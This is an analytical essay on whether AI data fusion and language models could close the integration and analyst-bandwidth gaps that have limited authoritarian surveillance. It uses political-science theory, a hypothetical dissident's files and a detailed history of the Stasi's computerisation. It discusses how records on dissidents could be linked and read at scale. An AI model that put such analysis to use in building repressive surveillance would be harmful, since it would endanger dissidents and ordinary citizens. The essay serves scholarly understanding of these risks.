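# Can AI close the integration gaps that have limited authoritarian surveillance?

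## What can limit a surveillance state

A surveillance state watches a large share of its own people, mainly to find and suppress opposition. The usual examples are East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) relied on informers and paper files until 1989, and present-day China, which has more than 600 million cameras according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). Such states have often gathered far more information than they could use. Two common explanations are that separate offices did not share the information they held, and that there were never enough people to read it.

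Both explanations matter more now because AI systems have become good at joining records and reading text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude AI models, describes a religious-affairs intelligence unit in China that once comprised many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An AI company like Anthropic can see what its users ask for, but much less of what their superiors do with the results. Whether the office controls people better than the old teams did depends on what limited those teams.

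### Five steps, and one woman's files

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes intelligence work as a cycle of six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The cycle ends with a policymaker who reads the product and makes a decision. A domestic security service also makes arrests, and much of its raw material consists of files that other offices keep on ordinary citizens. Its work is therefore better described as a chain of five steps: collecting, linking, reading, reporting upward and acting.

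Irena Kos is a hypothetical machinist in a provincial city. Four years ago the police held her overnight after a demonstration and opened a file on her. The railway authority has records of her three trips in the past two months to a port where the dockers are on strike. The security officer at her factory has reported that she is collecting signatures about unpaid overtime. The state has already collected accurate information about her, but it is spread across three offices, and each fact is unremarkable on its own.

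Suppose a state has records of a woman's petition, an old detention and three train journeys. To link them, it must recognize that they concern the same person, even though the police have her maiden name, a ticket clerk misspelled her married name, and the factory uses a staff number. Statisticians call this problem record linkage. Someone must then read the records, including a four-page factory report that arrived with nine hundred others that month. A reader who does reach that report must still judge what the records add up to. The woman may be bringing strike tactics home from the port, or she may have a sister who lives there.

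Suppose a surveillance system flags a factory worker who complains about unpaid overtime. Even if the official who reads the report is worried, the warning must pass through a district chief who may not want to forward it, because he told the capital last month that his factories were calm. If the warning gets through, someone with authority must still act by summoning her, having her dismissed, arresting her, or paying the overtime.

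The chance that surveillance succeeds in a given kind of case is *c × l × r × u × a*, where *c* is the chance that the state collects the relevant information, *l* that someone links it, *r* that someone interprets it correctly, *u* that the finding is reported upward, and *a* that the leadership acts on it. Each chance counts only cases that got past the previous step. Suppose one state collects well (0.9), links and interprets badly (0.3 each), and reports and acts fairly well (0.8 each). It succeeds about 5 times in 100, and software that raised linking and interpretation to 0.9 would increase that to about 47. Suppose another state also collects well (0.9) and is already fairly good at linking and interpretation (0.8 each), but its officials seldom report bad news and its leaders seldom act on what they hear (0.3 each). It also succeeds about 5 times in 100, but the same software would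 raise that only to just under 7.

An observer who saw only the failures could not tell these two states apart. Most of the disagreement about AI and authoritarian rule stems from different views on whether real governments are more like the first or the second.

### The integration gap and analyst bandwidth

The integration gap is the failure to combine information that different offices hold about the same person or event. It also occurs in democracies. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government, found that the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but someone had to ask for it and nobody did. The Commission recommended a network for sharing information across agencies. In *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, Kugler calls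 this the silo problem in present-day police technology, where licence-plate readers, face-recognition databases and social media monitoring were separate tools and connecting them took manual labour.

Analyst bandwidth is the amount of collected material that trained staff can read, judge and report on in a given time. How much it limits a state depends on what the state collects. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which shows where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, from spying, which shows what they said. Phones and payment cards made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen. A bureau that taps 2,000 lines, each in use for half an hour a day, records 1,000 hours of conversation daily. If each listener can cover six hours a day, the bureau needs about 167 of them. With 40, it can hear about a quarter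 of the recordings, not counting the time needed for translation and writing reports.

Hiring more listeners expands surveillance less than in proportion to their number. Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, who studies Chinese censorship, told the political scientist Rory Truex in an interview that governments before AI struggled to recruit, train and monitor people for the work (Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*). Monitoring them is especially hard because they have friends and grudges of their own, so other people have to watch them.

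The two limits also interact. If a service joined the three files on Irena Kos and did the same for everyone in her city, many more combinations would seem worth having someone read. A service that closes its integration gap without hiring anyone may only end up with a longer queue. Jennifer Pan of Stanford, Roberts's co-author, raised a related doubt in the same interview. AI models also produce enormous quantities of text, so she thinks it is unknown whether sorting through everything will end up costing less.

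### Four other things that could be in the way

Some rulers deliberately keep security offices separate because they have reason to fear a security chief who holds all the files. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for dividing the security forces so that none can overthrow the ruler. Other divisions are unplanned. Scholars of China use the term fragmented authoritarianism for a system in which agencies and localities bargain over policy because they cannot simply command one another. Software could merge the three files on Kos in an afternoon, but in either case someone would still have to permit it.

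Poor data also limits surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may underreport incidents when the capital wants stability and inflate threats when it wants vigilance. Citizens adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Roberts thinks AI could help somewhat, since a government could rely on a machine instead of people with their own interests. That would help where distortion arises when people read or report the information, but it would not correct a factory report that was false when the officer wrote it or capture a conversation that people no longer have in writing.

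Real opponents are also rare. In an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, a system is 99 percent accurate and one citizen in ten thousand is a genuine threat, so nearly everyone the system flags is innocent. More readers would get through the flagged cases faster, but most of those cases would still be false alarms.

The last obstacle is that leaders may be unable or unwilling to act on what they know. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also writes that today's autocracies are limited by the need for humans to carry out their orders, but that AI-enabled ones would not be. He and Lian differ over whether machines will take over summoning and arresting people as well as reading their files. That they will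 is a much larger claim than that AI can read the files. Even if they did, leaders with obedient police and accurate reports could still misjudge the situation.

### What "effective" means

People who call surveillance effective may mean that it can find a known person, find unknown opponents, or keep the regime in power. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

When the police look for a known person, they have a name and want to find the person's location, contacts and signed documents. This is mostly a matter of linking records. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper argued that the September 11 attacks showed the need to "efficiently locate, access, and aggregate information about specific suspects". They thought that mining data for terrorists nobody yet suspected would waste money and misdirect staff.

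Anastasopoulos and Lian warned against trying to find unknown opponents, which they hold differs in kind from recognising someone already on record. If a quieter workmate of Kos is the one planning a strike, and no office has a file on him, a system must pick him out of millions of people who also buy train tickets and complain about pay. Taipale (2007), in written testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, called the split between the two sorts of analysis a "generally false dichotomy". He has a point, since a search that begins with Kos will soon reach everyone who signed her petition, including people with no file. But that search starts from a lead. The rarity of real opponents causes the most difficulty in a scan of the whole population, which has no lead to start from.

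A regime can stay in power even if its surveillance is poor at identifying threats or predicting unrest. Pan argues that Chinese officials will tolerate a system that marks many innocent people as threats in order to avoid missing a real one. Such a state may be wrong about most of the people it punishes and still frighten everyone else into silence. A state with extensive surveillance can also be caught by surprise. Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, they did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026; the regime survived through live ammunition and foreign militias. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues instead that AI surveillance does suppress unrest and entrench governments. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver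 bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, reject the idea that the technology simply favours autocracies, and measuring the accuracy of facial recognition will not settle this disagreement.

### What the new tools do

Data fusion means combining records from several sources into one searchable picture of people, places and events. For Kos, it would put the detention, the journeys and the petition on a single screen. Anthropic describes an example from Iran, a case-management system called Arman, in which a person's file contains their national ID, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab headed "action". A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can read, translate, classify and summarise text, and write prose, code and database queries. It can turn the factory officer's four rambling pages into a few searchable fields, and an officer's plain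 question into a query. Kugler gives the example of asking for everyone who attended a certain protest, and where else the city's cameras have caught them. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. An agent with access to all three offices could search their databases, compare the spellings of her name, read the report and draft the memo.

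That covers linking, reading and the clerical part of reporting upward, but the district chief still decides whether to send the memo. The gains so far may also be mainly in monitoring people whom governments were already watching. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

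### Where evidence can come from

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Political theory can explain why a ruler might prefer divided agencies and why subordinates slant their reports, but measuring how much either harms a particular state requires case studies. The Stasi is an unusually well documented case. It tried for two decades to join up its files, and because its archives survived, historians can compare what the ministry knew with what East Germany's leaders did about it. But East Germany is only one state, and it fell long before language models existed. In China, data-sharing laws are evidence of what Beijing wants offices to hand over, and field studies can find out how far the offices comply.

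Controlled tests of AI models come closest to measuring linking and reading, because the experimenters know the right answers in advance, but they leave out office politics. Reports by AI companies that have caught security agencies using their products describe real work, but they cover only the agencies that were caught. Only statistical studies of surveillance and protest provide direct evidence on whether a regime keeps control, and they have to account for governments' tendency to put the most cameras where they already expect trouble.

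## Why authoritarian governments divide their agencies and receive bad information

Joining Irena Kos's three files takes someone's permission as well as software. Political scientists have written mostly about why that permission might not be granted, and about how some information is already false or missing when it reaches the first office.

### Offices that cannot command one another

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg introduced the idea of fragmented authoritarianism in *Policy Making in China* (1988). China's economic reforms had opened government agencies to foreign scholars, and officials described to them a system that looked little like a chain of command. Lieberthal restated the argument in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992).

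Every body in the Chinese state has a rank, and a ministry in Beijing has the same rank as a province, so neither can give the other orders. A project that needs both must have the consent of both, which in effect gives each a veto. They bargain until they agree or until someone who outranks them decides. The reforms made this bargaining more common. Localities could spend money from outside the central budget, and officials argued harder because they had less reason to fear a purge if they backed a losing proposal. Mertha (2009) concludes in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that a policy made at the centre shifts towards the aims of the agencies and regions that carry it out.

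Suppose the police in Kos's province want the railway authority's ticket records. The two bodies have equal rank, so the police have no right to demand the data. The railway authority gains nothing by handing the records over and would share the blame for any leak, though it might agree if the police put more officers in its freight yards. The party secretary above them both could order the transfer, but he has other priorities.

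Nina Halpern, in a chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton's volume, distinguished two causes of poor coordination. Leaders may not know what their agencies know, or they may know it but face agencies with divided authority and different goals. These problems reinforce each other, because an agency that monopolises the information in its field ends up making the decisions there. Before 1982, for example, China set its science budget by adding up the ministries' requests, because the commission in charge had no real authority to judge them.

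Between 1980 and 1982 the Chinese government created six research centres to advise the premier, Zhao Ziyang, and his colleagues. The centres borrowed specialists from ministries, universities and academies, so the leaders depended less on what each ministry chose to tell them. Halpern thought the new information had probably strengthened the central government on balance, even as money and other resources moved away from it. This gives some reason to expect that AI could do the same, but the research centres had no power to command a ministry. Halpern lists three remedies for poor coordination: pooling information, redistributing authority and changing the incentives of lower-level officials. Data fusion pools information but does not redistribute authority or change incentives.

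On this account, the integration gap is an unintended product of bureaucracy, and software will probably close it only where someone with enough rank insists. Otherwise the agencies will bargain over the platform too, including who hosts it and who may search it. Lieberthal found the worst fragmentation between the ministries and the provinces, while power below the provinces was highly concentrated. This suggests that integration will succeed earlier within counties, where a leader might join all three of Kos's files long before two provinces agree to exchange theirs.

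It is uncertain how well this describes the police. Lieberthal divided the Chinese state into six clusters of agencies and admitted that his model rested overwhelmingly on research into one of them, the economic cluster. No scholar he knew of had gained enough access to the civilian security agencies to say much about them. Chapters on education, personnel and the army found much less bargaining, and he concluded that bargaining flourishes where tangible resources are at stake, each side needs the other, and the rules are unclear. Personal data does not fit these conditions neatly, because an agency that shares a database keeps the data and loses only its monopoly on it.

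Mertha's 2009 revision kept the bargaining rules but added new participants: officials on the edge of an issue, journalists, and staff of non-governmental organisations. They get in through disagreements between agencies. Opponents of one dam project shifted their argument from economic development to a 2,000-year-old irrigation works nearby, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a reason to join the dispute. Mertha holds that such divisions give activists room to work without the coercive apparatus suppressing them. If he is right, the agencies' reluctance to share information protects some citizens as well as the agencies, and a platform that overcame it would weaken that protection as well as improve efficiency.

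### Services that a ruler keeps apart

Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that autocrats face a "coercive dilemma" because they cannot organise their security services to be as effective as possible against both coups and popular unrest. A ruler who mainly fears a coup creates several services with overlapping jobs and no coordinator, and staffs them from a narrow social group. Each service then has rivals who would benefit from exposing its plots, and none is strong enough to seize power easily. A ruler who mainly fears the public wants one coordinated service that recruits widely.

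Splitting the security services worsens the intelligence they gather. Agents from a narrow group hear little of what everyone else is saying, and no single office has all the information. The political scientist Joseph Wright, summarising the book in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), adds that competing services have reason to give their superiors inaccurate information and to spend their time reporting on one another. Services that cannot identify opponents tend to hurt more people. Greitens told an interviewer from the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence fell over the 1950s in Taiwan, which had a unified apparatus, but rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who had several agencies and no coordinating authority.

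Greitens's staffing figures complicate the comparison. Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 people, and East Germany had one officer for every 166, or one for every 67 including informants. The Philippines had one for every 1,120, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, another divided apparatus, had one for every 5,090. The unified services in this group were also far larger relative to population, so the divided ones had both an integration gap and few analysts. East Germany's better intelligence could be due as much to its number of officers and informants as to its single ministry.

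Good software gives a ruler no reason to connect agencies he has chosen to keep separate. He might buy each agency its own system and make sure the systems do not connect. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance, argues that China's leaders have likewise divided surveillance among rival agencies.

A ruler could keep the services separate and have a copy of everything they collect sent to his own office. This once required a large staff of analysts, any of whom might leak or conspire, but a few technicians with language models might now be enough. Whoever runs the system would still hold everyone's files, including the ruler's, but a dozen people are easier to watch than thousands. This is probably the best reason to think that AI eases the coercive dilemma rather than just being constrained by it.

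Some of Greitens's reviewers doubted that the dilemma was so strict. Risa Brooks, writing in Feaver and colleagues' roundtable, noted that some communist governments in Eastern Europe avoided coups with a centralised apparatus, through close monitoring by the party and a professional army. Hosni Mubarak held off a coup in Egypt for three decades by striking a bargain with the military. Brooks also saw a risk of circularity, because a ruler who has dealt with the danger of a coup by other means will look to researchers like one who never feared it. Greitens replied that rulers usually use such methods alongside divided agencies, not instead of them, but she called this an intuition because nobody had the cross-national data to test it.

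Wright raised a measurement problem that also applies to data platforms. Greitens counts the joint police command that Marcos created in 1975 as evidence of fragmentation, although a joint command could also be a sign of integration. A shared database could be just as ambiguous, since it may unite the services that use it or give the ruler another way to play them off against each other.

### Whether rulers can reorganise

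Divided agencies may be only a temporary obstacle, because rulers sometimes merge them when the danger changes. Greitens classes Chile's security apparatus as fragmented from 1973 to 1977 and as unitary afterwards, under a single new agency. She dates East Germany's coordinated apparatus from 1953, the year of a workers' uprising there. Lieberthal found no rule that stopped China's top leaders from redistributing authority as they saw fit. A government frightened by mass protests might merge its security services and their databases, using software that already exists.

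Greitens thinks rulers can redesign their security services most easily in about their first three years, when they have just shown the strength to take power. After that, the agencies have the means and motive to defend their positions. The information rulers receive then helps keep the arrangement in place. Divided services mostly report coup threats, so the ruler keeps believing that a coup is the threat he should fear, while a unified service is more likely to warn him that he has prepared for the wrong threat. It should follow that unified services split more readily than divided ones merge.

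Wright thinks the security services have more power than Greitens's account allows, even early in a ruler's tenure. He cites Jun Koga Sudduth's finding that leaders reorganise their security forces when the risk of a coup is low, because doing so when the risk is high may provoke one. Greitens sees little conflict with her account, since Sudduth found the same three-year window for purges. On either view, agencies would be expected to merge their files after a change of ruler or a severe shock, and the availability of a better product would not be enough to make them do so.

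It is hard to tell whether recent leaders have unified their agencies. Kim Jong-un inherited a divided apparatus in North Korea and has had more than 300 people executed, mostly senior officials. Van Jackson, another of the reviewers, took this as a sign that Kim was unifying his security services, but conceded that it could equally be a sign of new division. In China, Xi Jinping has strengthened the party centre, and Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, asked whether this had made the older model obsolete. Lim studied the policy of fusing military and civilian industry, for which Xi set up a central commission in 2017, chaired by himself. Four years later, Lim could not conclude that authority was no longer fragmented. A dozen defence conglomerates still controlled their own sectors, and the planning agency, the regulator of state firms and the military seemed to have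 different aims. Grunberg, in a dissertation on China's energy administration, describes such high-level coordinating bodies, known as leading small groups, as institutional "fixes" for the structural faults that the model identified.

A leader can create a commission in a day, but changing what the offices below it do takes much longer. AI may still make merging agencies more attractive. A ruler who merged his security services in 1985 got a warehouse of paper that few people could read, while one who merges them now gets records he can search. That might be enough to persuade a ruler who was undecided.

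### Fear and the loss of information

Even a ruler who merges everything may not know whether people support him. Wintrobe (2012) observes in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter from a 1998 book, that dictators have enormous power over their subjects but cannot know what they think. Frightened people applaud whether or not they support the ruler, so the more he represses them, the less he can learn from their applause.

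Scott Gehlbach and his co-authors, in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), used a formal model of this problem to ask whether repression leaves a ruler less secure. A ruler who cannot gauge public opinion may deploy his forces unnecessarily or fail to deploy them when he needs them. But repression also deters challengers, and the opposition is as unsure of his popularity as he is.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a ruler loses 10 for each month he puts troops on the streets and 100 if an uprising meets no troops, and that troops always stop an uprising. In a country where people complain openly, he can see that the chance of an uprising is 60 percent in one month out of ten and 1 percent in each of the others. He calls out the troops for that one month. Over the ten months he expects to lose 19, with 10 from using the troops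 and 9 from the 1 percent risk in each of the other nine months.

If fear silences everyone but the risks stay the same, every month looks the same to the ruler, with an average 6.9 percent chance of an uprising. That is too low to justify calling out the troops, so he never does, and he expects to lose 69, which is 50 more than if people talked. But fear also prevents some uprisings. If it cuts the average monthly chance below 1.9 percent, he does better than he would if people talked.

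A system that could identify the dangerous month would be worth up to 50 to the ruler of the silent country. He therefore has the most to gain from AI, but his public provides the least informative data to train it on. This part of the problem is an unintended by-product of repression, not a technical fault, and joining files does not uncover opinions that nobody has expressed. Software might still help if people reveal their views through what they buy, whom they visit or what they write to friends.

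In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Because this dislike is hidden, a government can seem unshakeable and then collapse after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

In a hypothetical example, each of ten machinists in Kos's workshop would join a walkout once enough others had. One would go alone. Two would go once two others were out, and the remaining seven would need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. One person walks out, nobody follows, and the workforce looks loyal. The next morning, one of the two who needed two others argues with the foreman and now needs only one. He joins the first man, which brings out the other machinist who needed two. That makes three, and the rest follow one by one until the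 workshop is empty.

A system that recorded every public statement in the workshop would have found almost no difference between the two mornings. It might have done better if it had overheard the argument or read any private messages in which the machinists complained about the foreman. Kuran's theory therefore allows for useful surveillance, but it implies that forecasting an uprising is much harder than finding known critics, and that the machinist himself may not have known what he would do.

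Surveillance can also make people less willing to speak openly. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Governments that advertise all-seeing AI get more self-censorship than their actual monitoring could produce, but the resulting signs of compliance mislead them about how much discontent there is. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. That may be optimistic, because people who know the system is often wrong can still censor themselves for fear of being wrongly flagged.

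### Officials who report what pleases

Like citizens, officials hide information. *The Logic of Governance in China* draws on Zhou's repeated visits to a township in northern China between 2004 and 2015, where he watched local officials carry out orders from above. He describes how they colluded with one another and often complied only symbolically. He also borrows an argument from economics that as an organisation grows, its chain of command lengthens, more people hold private information they can use to their own advantage, and losses grow faster than the organisation does.

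If news of trouble in a township passes through four offices on its way to the capital, and each forwards 80 percent of the bad news it receives, about 41 percent arrives. A platform that let the capital read the township's own entries would remove all four losses by technical means alone. But the officer who types the entries would then know that the capital was reading them. If he left out half of what he used to write down, the capital would get 50 percent, only slightly more than before.

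How much this harms a system depends on where its data comes from. Automatic records, such as those from ticket gates, should help more than written reports because they don't depend on officials with careers to protect. Anastasopoulos and Lian add a source of distortion unrelated to local officials, which is that private vendors overstate the reliability of the systems they sell. Researchers have also run experiments on how distorted training data affects models.

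Zhou sees a deeper tension that software could make worse. When the centre takes decisions away from the county and township offices that know most about local problems, those offices become worse at solving them. When it hands decisions back, it fears losing control. The centre can collect data and still leave decisions to local offices, but leaders who see everything on a screen may be tempted to decide for themselves. The factory officer who could have settled Kos's overtime complaint in a week would then have to wait for instructions.

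### Legibility and its limits

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott gave a general account of why states want all this information. He argued that governments make society "legible" by reducing it to categories that officials can count and compare. Permanent surnames, for example, made it easier to tax and conscript people. Kos's two surnames are a small failure of the same effort. Scott warned that these categories leave out local knowledge, and that planners do great damage when they treat them as a complete picture of society.

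Part of this problem is technical. *Information capacity and social order* (2022), a study of local government in China, shows officials adopting platforms to connect "information islands", their term for databases that departments keep separate. It concludes that legibility depends on integrating information as well as collecting it. By that reasoning, a state increases legibility when it fuses data it already holds.

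Language models may also weaken one of Scott's points. The officials he describes had to reduce people to categories because nobody could read a million descriptions. A model can search the factory officer's four pages as he wrote them, including the mention of the sister in the port, so less local detail is lost in filing. But people tend to be reduced to categories again when someone has to decide who may board a train.

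China's pandemic Health Code, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe it, reduced a complicated medical judgment to green, yellow or red. This made people easy to control. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. The database would then have falsely listed those depositors as health risks.

The table sets out what each explanation implies for a government that buys good data-fusion software and language models.

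| Explanation | Where the gap comes from | What should happen with good software | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tools and too few readers | Technical limits | Linking and reading improve soon after purchase, whoever is in charge | Offices with working software still keep their records apart |
| Fragmented authoritarianism | Unintended product of bureaucracy | Files merge inside a county or an agency, but between equals only on a superior's order | Agencies of equal rank share fully without such an order |
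| Coup-proofing | The ruler's choice | Each service gets its own system, and at most the ruler's staff see across them | A ruler who fears a coup lets one service hold all the files |
| Dictator's dilemma | By-product of repression | Leaders learn more about conduct but little more about their real support | Leaders judge public support better even as repression tightens |
| Preference falsification | Citizens protecting themselves | Police find known critics but miss sudden mass protests | Systems reliably forecast uprisings from private messages or behaviour |
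| Slanted reporting | Officials protecting themselves | Automatic records improve what leaders know, while written reports do so much less | Officials report more bad news once the capital can read their entries |
| Legibility | Partly technical, partly the simplifying categories | Control improves over whatever the categories capture, and people move to what they miss | Accuracy holds up after people learn how the system classifies them |

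## Stasi archives: the attempt to join the files, 1969 to 1989

In 1969 Erich Mielke, East Germany's Minister for State Security, put one office in charge of joining the ministry's files by computer, and the ministry bought the machines. When the state collapsed twenty years later, his departments were still running their own databases. Joining the files should have been easy in East Germany. Greitens counts its security apparatus among the unified ones, so the ministry had no rival service to bargain with, and Mielke could order his officers to pool what they knew.

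Two historians have studied the attempt through the ministry's surviving papers. Bergien (2017), in *»Big Data« als Vision*, compares it with the computerisation of West Germany's federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). Booß (2021), in *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia"), covers the ministry's handling of information from its early years to its end. Many of the electronic data carriers did not survive, and Booß warns that the remaining paper records make the ministry look more old-fashioned than it was by 1989. Those records also contain many complaints from computing staff, who had reason to exaggerate when they wanted more people or more obedience.

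### Two card indexes and a name check

The Stasi kept its central record of people on cards, according to the reference guide of the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive that now holds the ministry's papers. An F16 card gave a person's name, date of birth, address and occupation. If a unit had an open case on that person, the card usually also carried a registration number, such as IV 1192/64, but did not show what the case was. To find out, a clerk had to look up the number in a separate index, F22, which was arranged by number and gave the type of case, its code name, the unit and the officer in charge. The F22 cards carried no personal details.

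The ministry split the indexes for secrecy. Informers and suspects both had registration numbers, so a clerk who saw only the F16 card could not tell them apart. Until 1960 the colour of a card had shown the type of case. Mielke replaced the coloured cards with uniform ones because the colours revealed too much.

Suppose Irena Kos had been an East German, and the officer who watched her factory wanted to open a case on her because of the petition. He first had to send a search request to Department XII, the records department, where clerks looked for her F16 card. If she had none, or if it pointed only to closed material in the archive, his unit could register her and take responsibility for her. If another unit had already registered her, his normally could not, because the rules allowed only one active registration per person. For sensitive cases, the clerks had special cards that named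 only the responsible unit and officer, and he had to get the rest from that officer.

The unit responsible for Kos could also send a card with her basic details to the offices that covered her home and workplace. The card named the officer interested in her but gave no reason. When those offices learned something about her, they passed it on at his request. The ministry thus had a workable paper system for handling a known person when several offices held information about them. An officer could find out who held the information, but not what it was.

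The system worked less well for an officer who began with a question instead of a name, such as who had applied to emigrate and also worked with explosives. Units kept other indexes for such searches. From 1965 they all had to use edge-notched cards, on which the position of the notches coded facts about a person. In 1974 the ministry added a simpler index for people who did not yet seem important enough for a notched card, which Booß calls a successful improvisation. From 1980 it used cards that each stood for one characteristic, with room for up to 7,000 numbered people. A clerk could lay one card over another and see light through the holes of anyone who had both characteristics. But each unit had its own set, so an officer with a question about the whole country had to ask unit by unit.

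Units also had little reason to look beyond their own field. The ministry's headquarters eventually had 13 main departments, each responsible for a defined area such as transport or radio espionage, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. As early as 1958, inspectors visiting the office in Gransee, a rural district north of Berlin, found that officers had neither used nor passed on information outside their remit. Booß writes that the inspectors blamed this for the neglect of a suspected case of espionage and a problem with poisoned sheep.

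### Three computers from Siemens

By the late 1960s officials in both German states were complaining of a flood of information. Some Stasi departments had already turned to computers without waiting for headquarters. The group that controlled travel planned a database to handle the entry applications that followed East Germany's agreements to let West Berliners visit. The foreign intelligence branch and the cipher department wanted their own computing centres. Bergien calls this "computerisation from below". Each department was solving its own problem, and each success added to what a common system would have to replace.

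Mielke's Order 21/69 gave control of computing to ZAIG, the Central Evaluation and Information Group. ZAIG already had some experience standardising work across departments, having introduced a uniform system for evaluating reports in 1965 (Stasi-Mediathek). It answered directly to the minister and eventually had technical authority over both the records department and the computing centre. Also in 1969, the ministry used a cover story to buy three Siemens 4004/45 mainframes and a document-retrieval program called GOLEM. They cost about 23 million Valutamark, East Germany's accounting unit for trade with the West, which was equal to the West German mark.

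Booß traces the high expectations to cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves through feedback, which was fashionable in East German planning. A new generation of evaluators hoped that secret-police information could help steer both the ministry and the socialist state.

The ministry first needed programmers, who were scarce in both East and West Germany. Its computing centre grew from 100 people in 1969 to almost 400 in 1980. In 1972 the ministry made its data-entry staff second lieutenants so it could pay them 50 percent more than other state offices paid for the same work. Two or three years later it set up its own team of developers inside Robotron, which Flury (2025) describes in *Counting on Computers* as the country's most important producer of hardware and software. The team's members became Stasi officers, "more or less voluntarily" in Bergien's words, and worked on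 software for a central database of persons.

### SIRA, ZEVAS and the ZPDB

The foreign intelligence branch under Markus Wolf quickly began using the new equipment. It built a research system called SIRA on Siemens's GOLEM software and used it to record essentially everything its spies obtained around the world (Stasi-Mediathek). SIRA served the branch that had commissioned it and did not depend on anyone else's cooperation.

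ZAIG, meanwhile, wrote its own software from the early 1970s to make the ministry less dependent on Western technology. It then designed ZEVAS, an umbrella system that would have joined the ministry's existing databases. ZEVAS failed, in large part because Wolf's branch feared that its own system, built on Siemens software, would not fit into it. That fear may well have been justified. The branch also did not want to lose a working system, which it owed to the same 1969 purchase that gave the ministry its start in computing.

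In the mid-1970s, ZAIG began its next attempt, the ZPDB, the central database of persons. Every operational unit was to enter what it learned about people and events. The Bundesarchiv lists seven subject files. One was for hostile remarks and passive resistance, where Kos's petition might have ended up, and others covered treason, escapes across the border and the unlawful possession of weapons or poisons. Harry Bochmann, the ZAIG officer responsible for computing, wanted the database to also point researchers to connections they had not thought to ask about.

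In August 1975 two representatives of Main Department IX, which ran criminal investigations, told Bochmann that the project was "too broadly conceived". They saw no guarantee that it would meet all their needs and preferred to build their own database. By 1980 Wolf had made it known that he did not think his branch needed to take part. After the ZPDB went into live use in 1982, Bochmann's staff had to deal with units that tried to bypass it by setting up what an official in 1986 called "little decentralised databases".

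ZAIG cracked down hard on some of the databases that departments had set up without its approval, but its reach into the departments was limited. By 1979 the regional administrations and most main departments had evaluation and control groups, which handled computing among other things. In the regions these groups worked as staff to the head of the administration (Stasi-Mediathek). A computing officer there might therefore have had to enforce ZAIG's rules against his own superior.

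The departments had a practical complaint as well as a motive to hoard information. Bergien treats control over information as a source of power inside an organisation, and Wolf certainly had a lot to protect, but the centre also could not give departments what they needed in reasonable time. Early in 1985 even the ministry's college in Potsdam asked ZAIG for staff to set up a programming department, because neither ZAIG nor the computing centre had any capacity to spare for it. Foreign intelligence and then the department for travel and border control acquired their own computing centres, and when office computers appeared in the mid-1980s, departments rushed to get them. Bergien finds that these separate systems made the departments that used them more efficient.

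His reading seems more convincing, because hoarding alone would not explain why a college wanted programmers. It also matters for what better software could do, since departments that kept their own databases mainly because the central one was slow and badly suited to their work might have joined a good one willingly, while those that wanted to keep their files from others would not have. The Stasi had both kinds of department, and Main Department IX could have been either.

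### What became faster

The records department handled 2.2 million queries about people in 1968 and about 14.6 million in 1988. The 1988 figure is some 40,000 a day, in a country of fewer than 17 million people. A check took four or five weeks at the end of the 1960s and a few days by the late 1980s.

The ministry owed this gain mainly to SAVO, an electronic version of its main card index, and to teleprinters. The ambitious ZPDB contributed little. SAVO contained the most important details from the F16 cards and largely replaced them in everyday checks. It probably succeeded in part because it required no new work from officers. They had always had to register a person with the records department before they could claim the case, whereas the ZPDB required them to do extra work for the benefit of others.

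Some departments also produced leads they could not have found in a paper index. From 1976 the ministry stored records of all travel between the two German states electronically. By searching its travel databases, the border and travel department found 3,500 initial leads and 560 better-developed ones in 1979 and 1980, mostly about West German visitors. The radio interception department listened in on the West German police's microwave links and built a partial copy of their wanted files. In the second half of the 1980s it drew about 100,000 leads a year from that copy.

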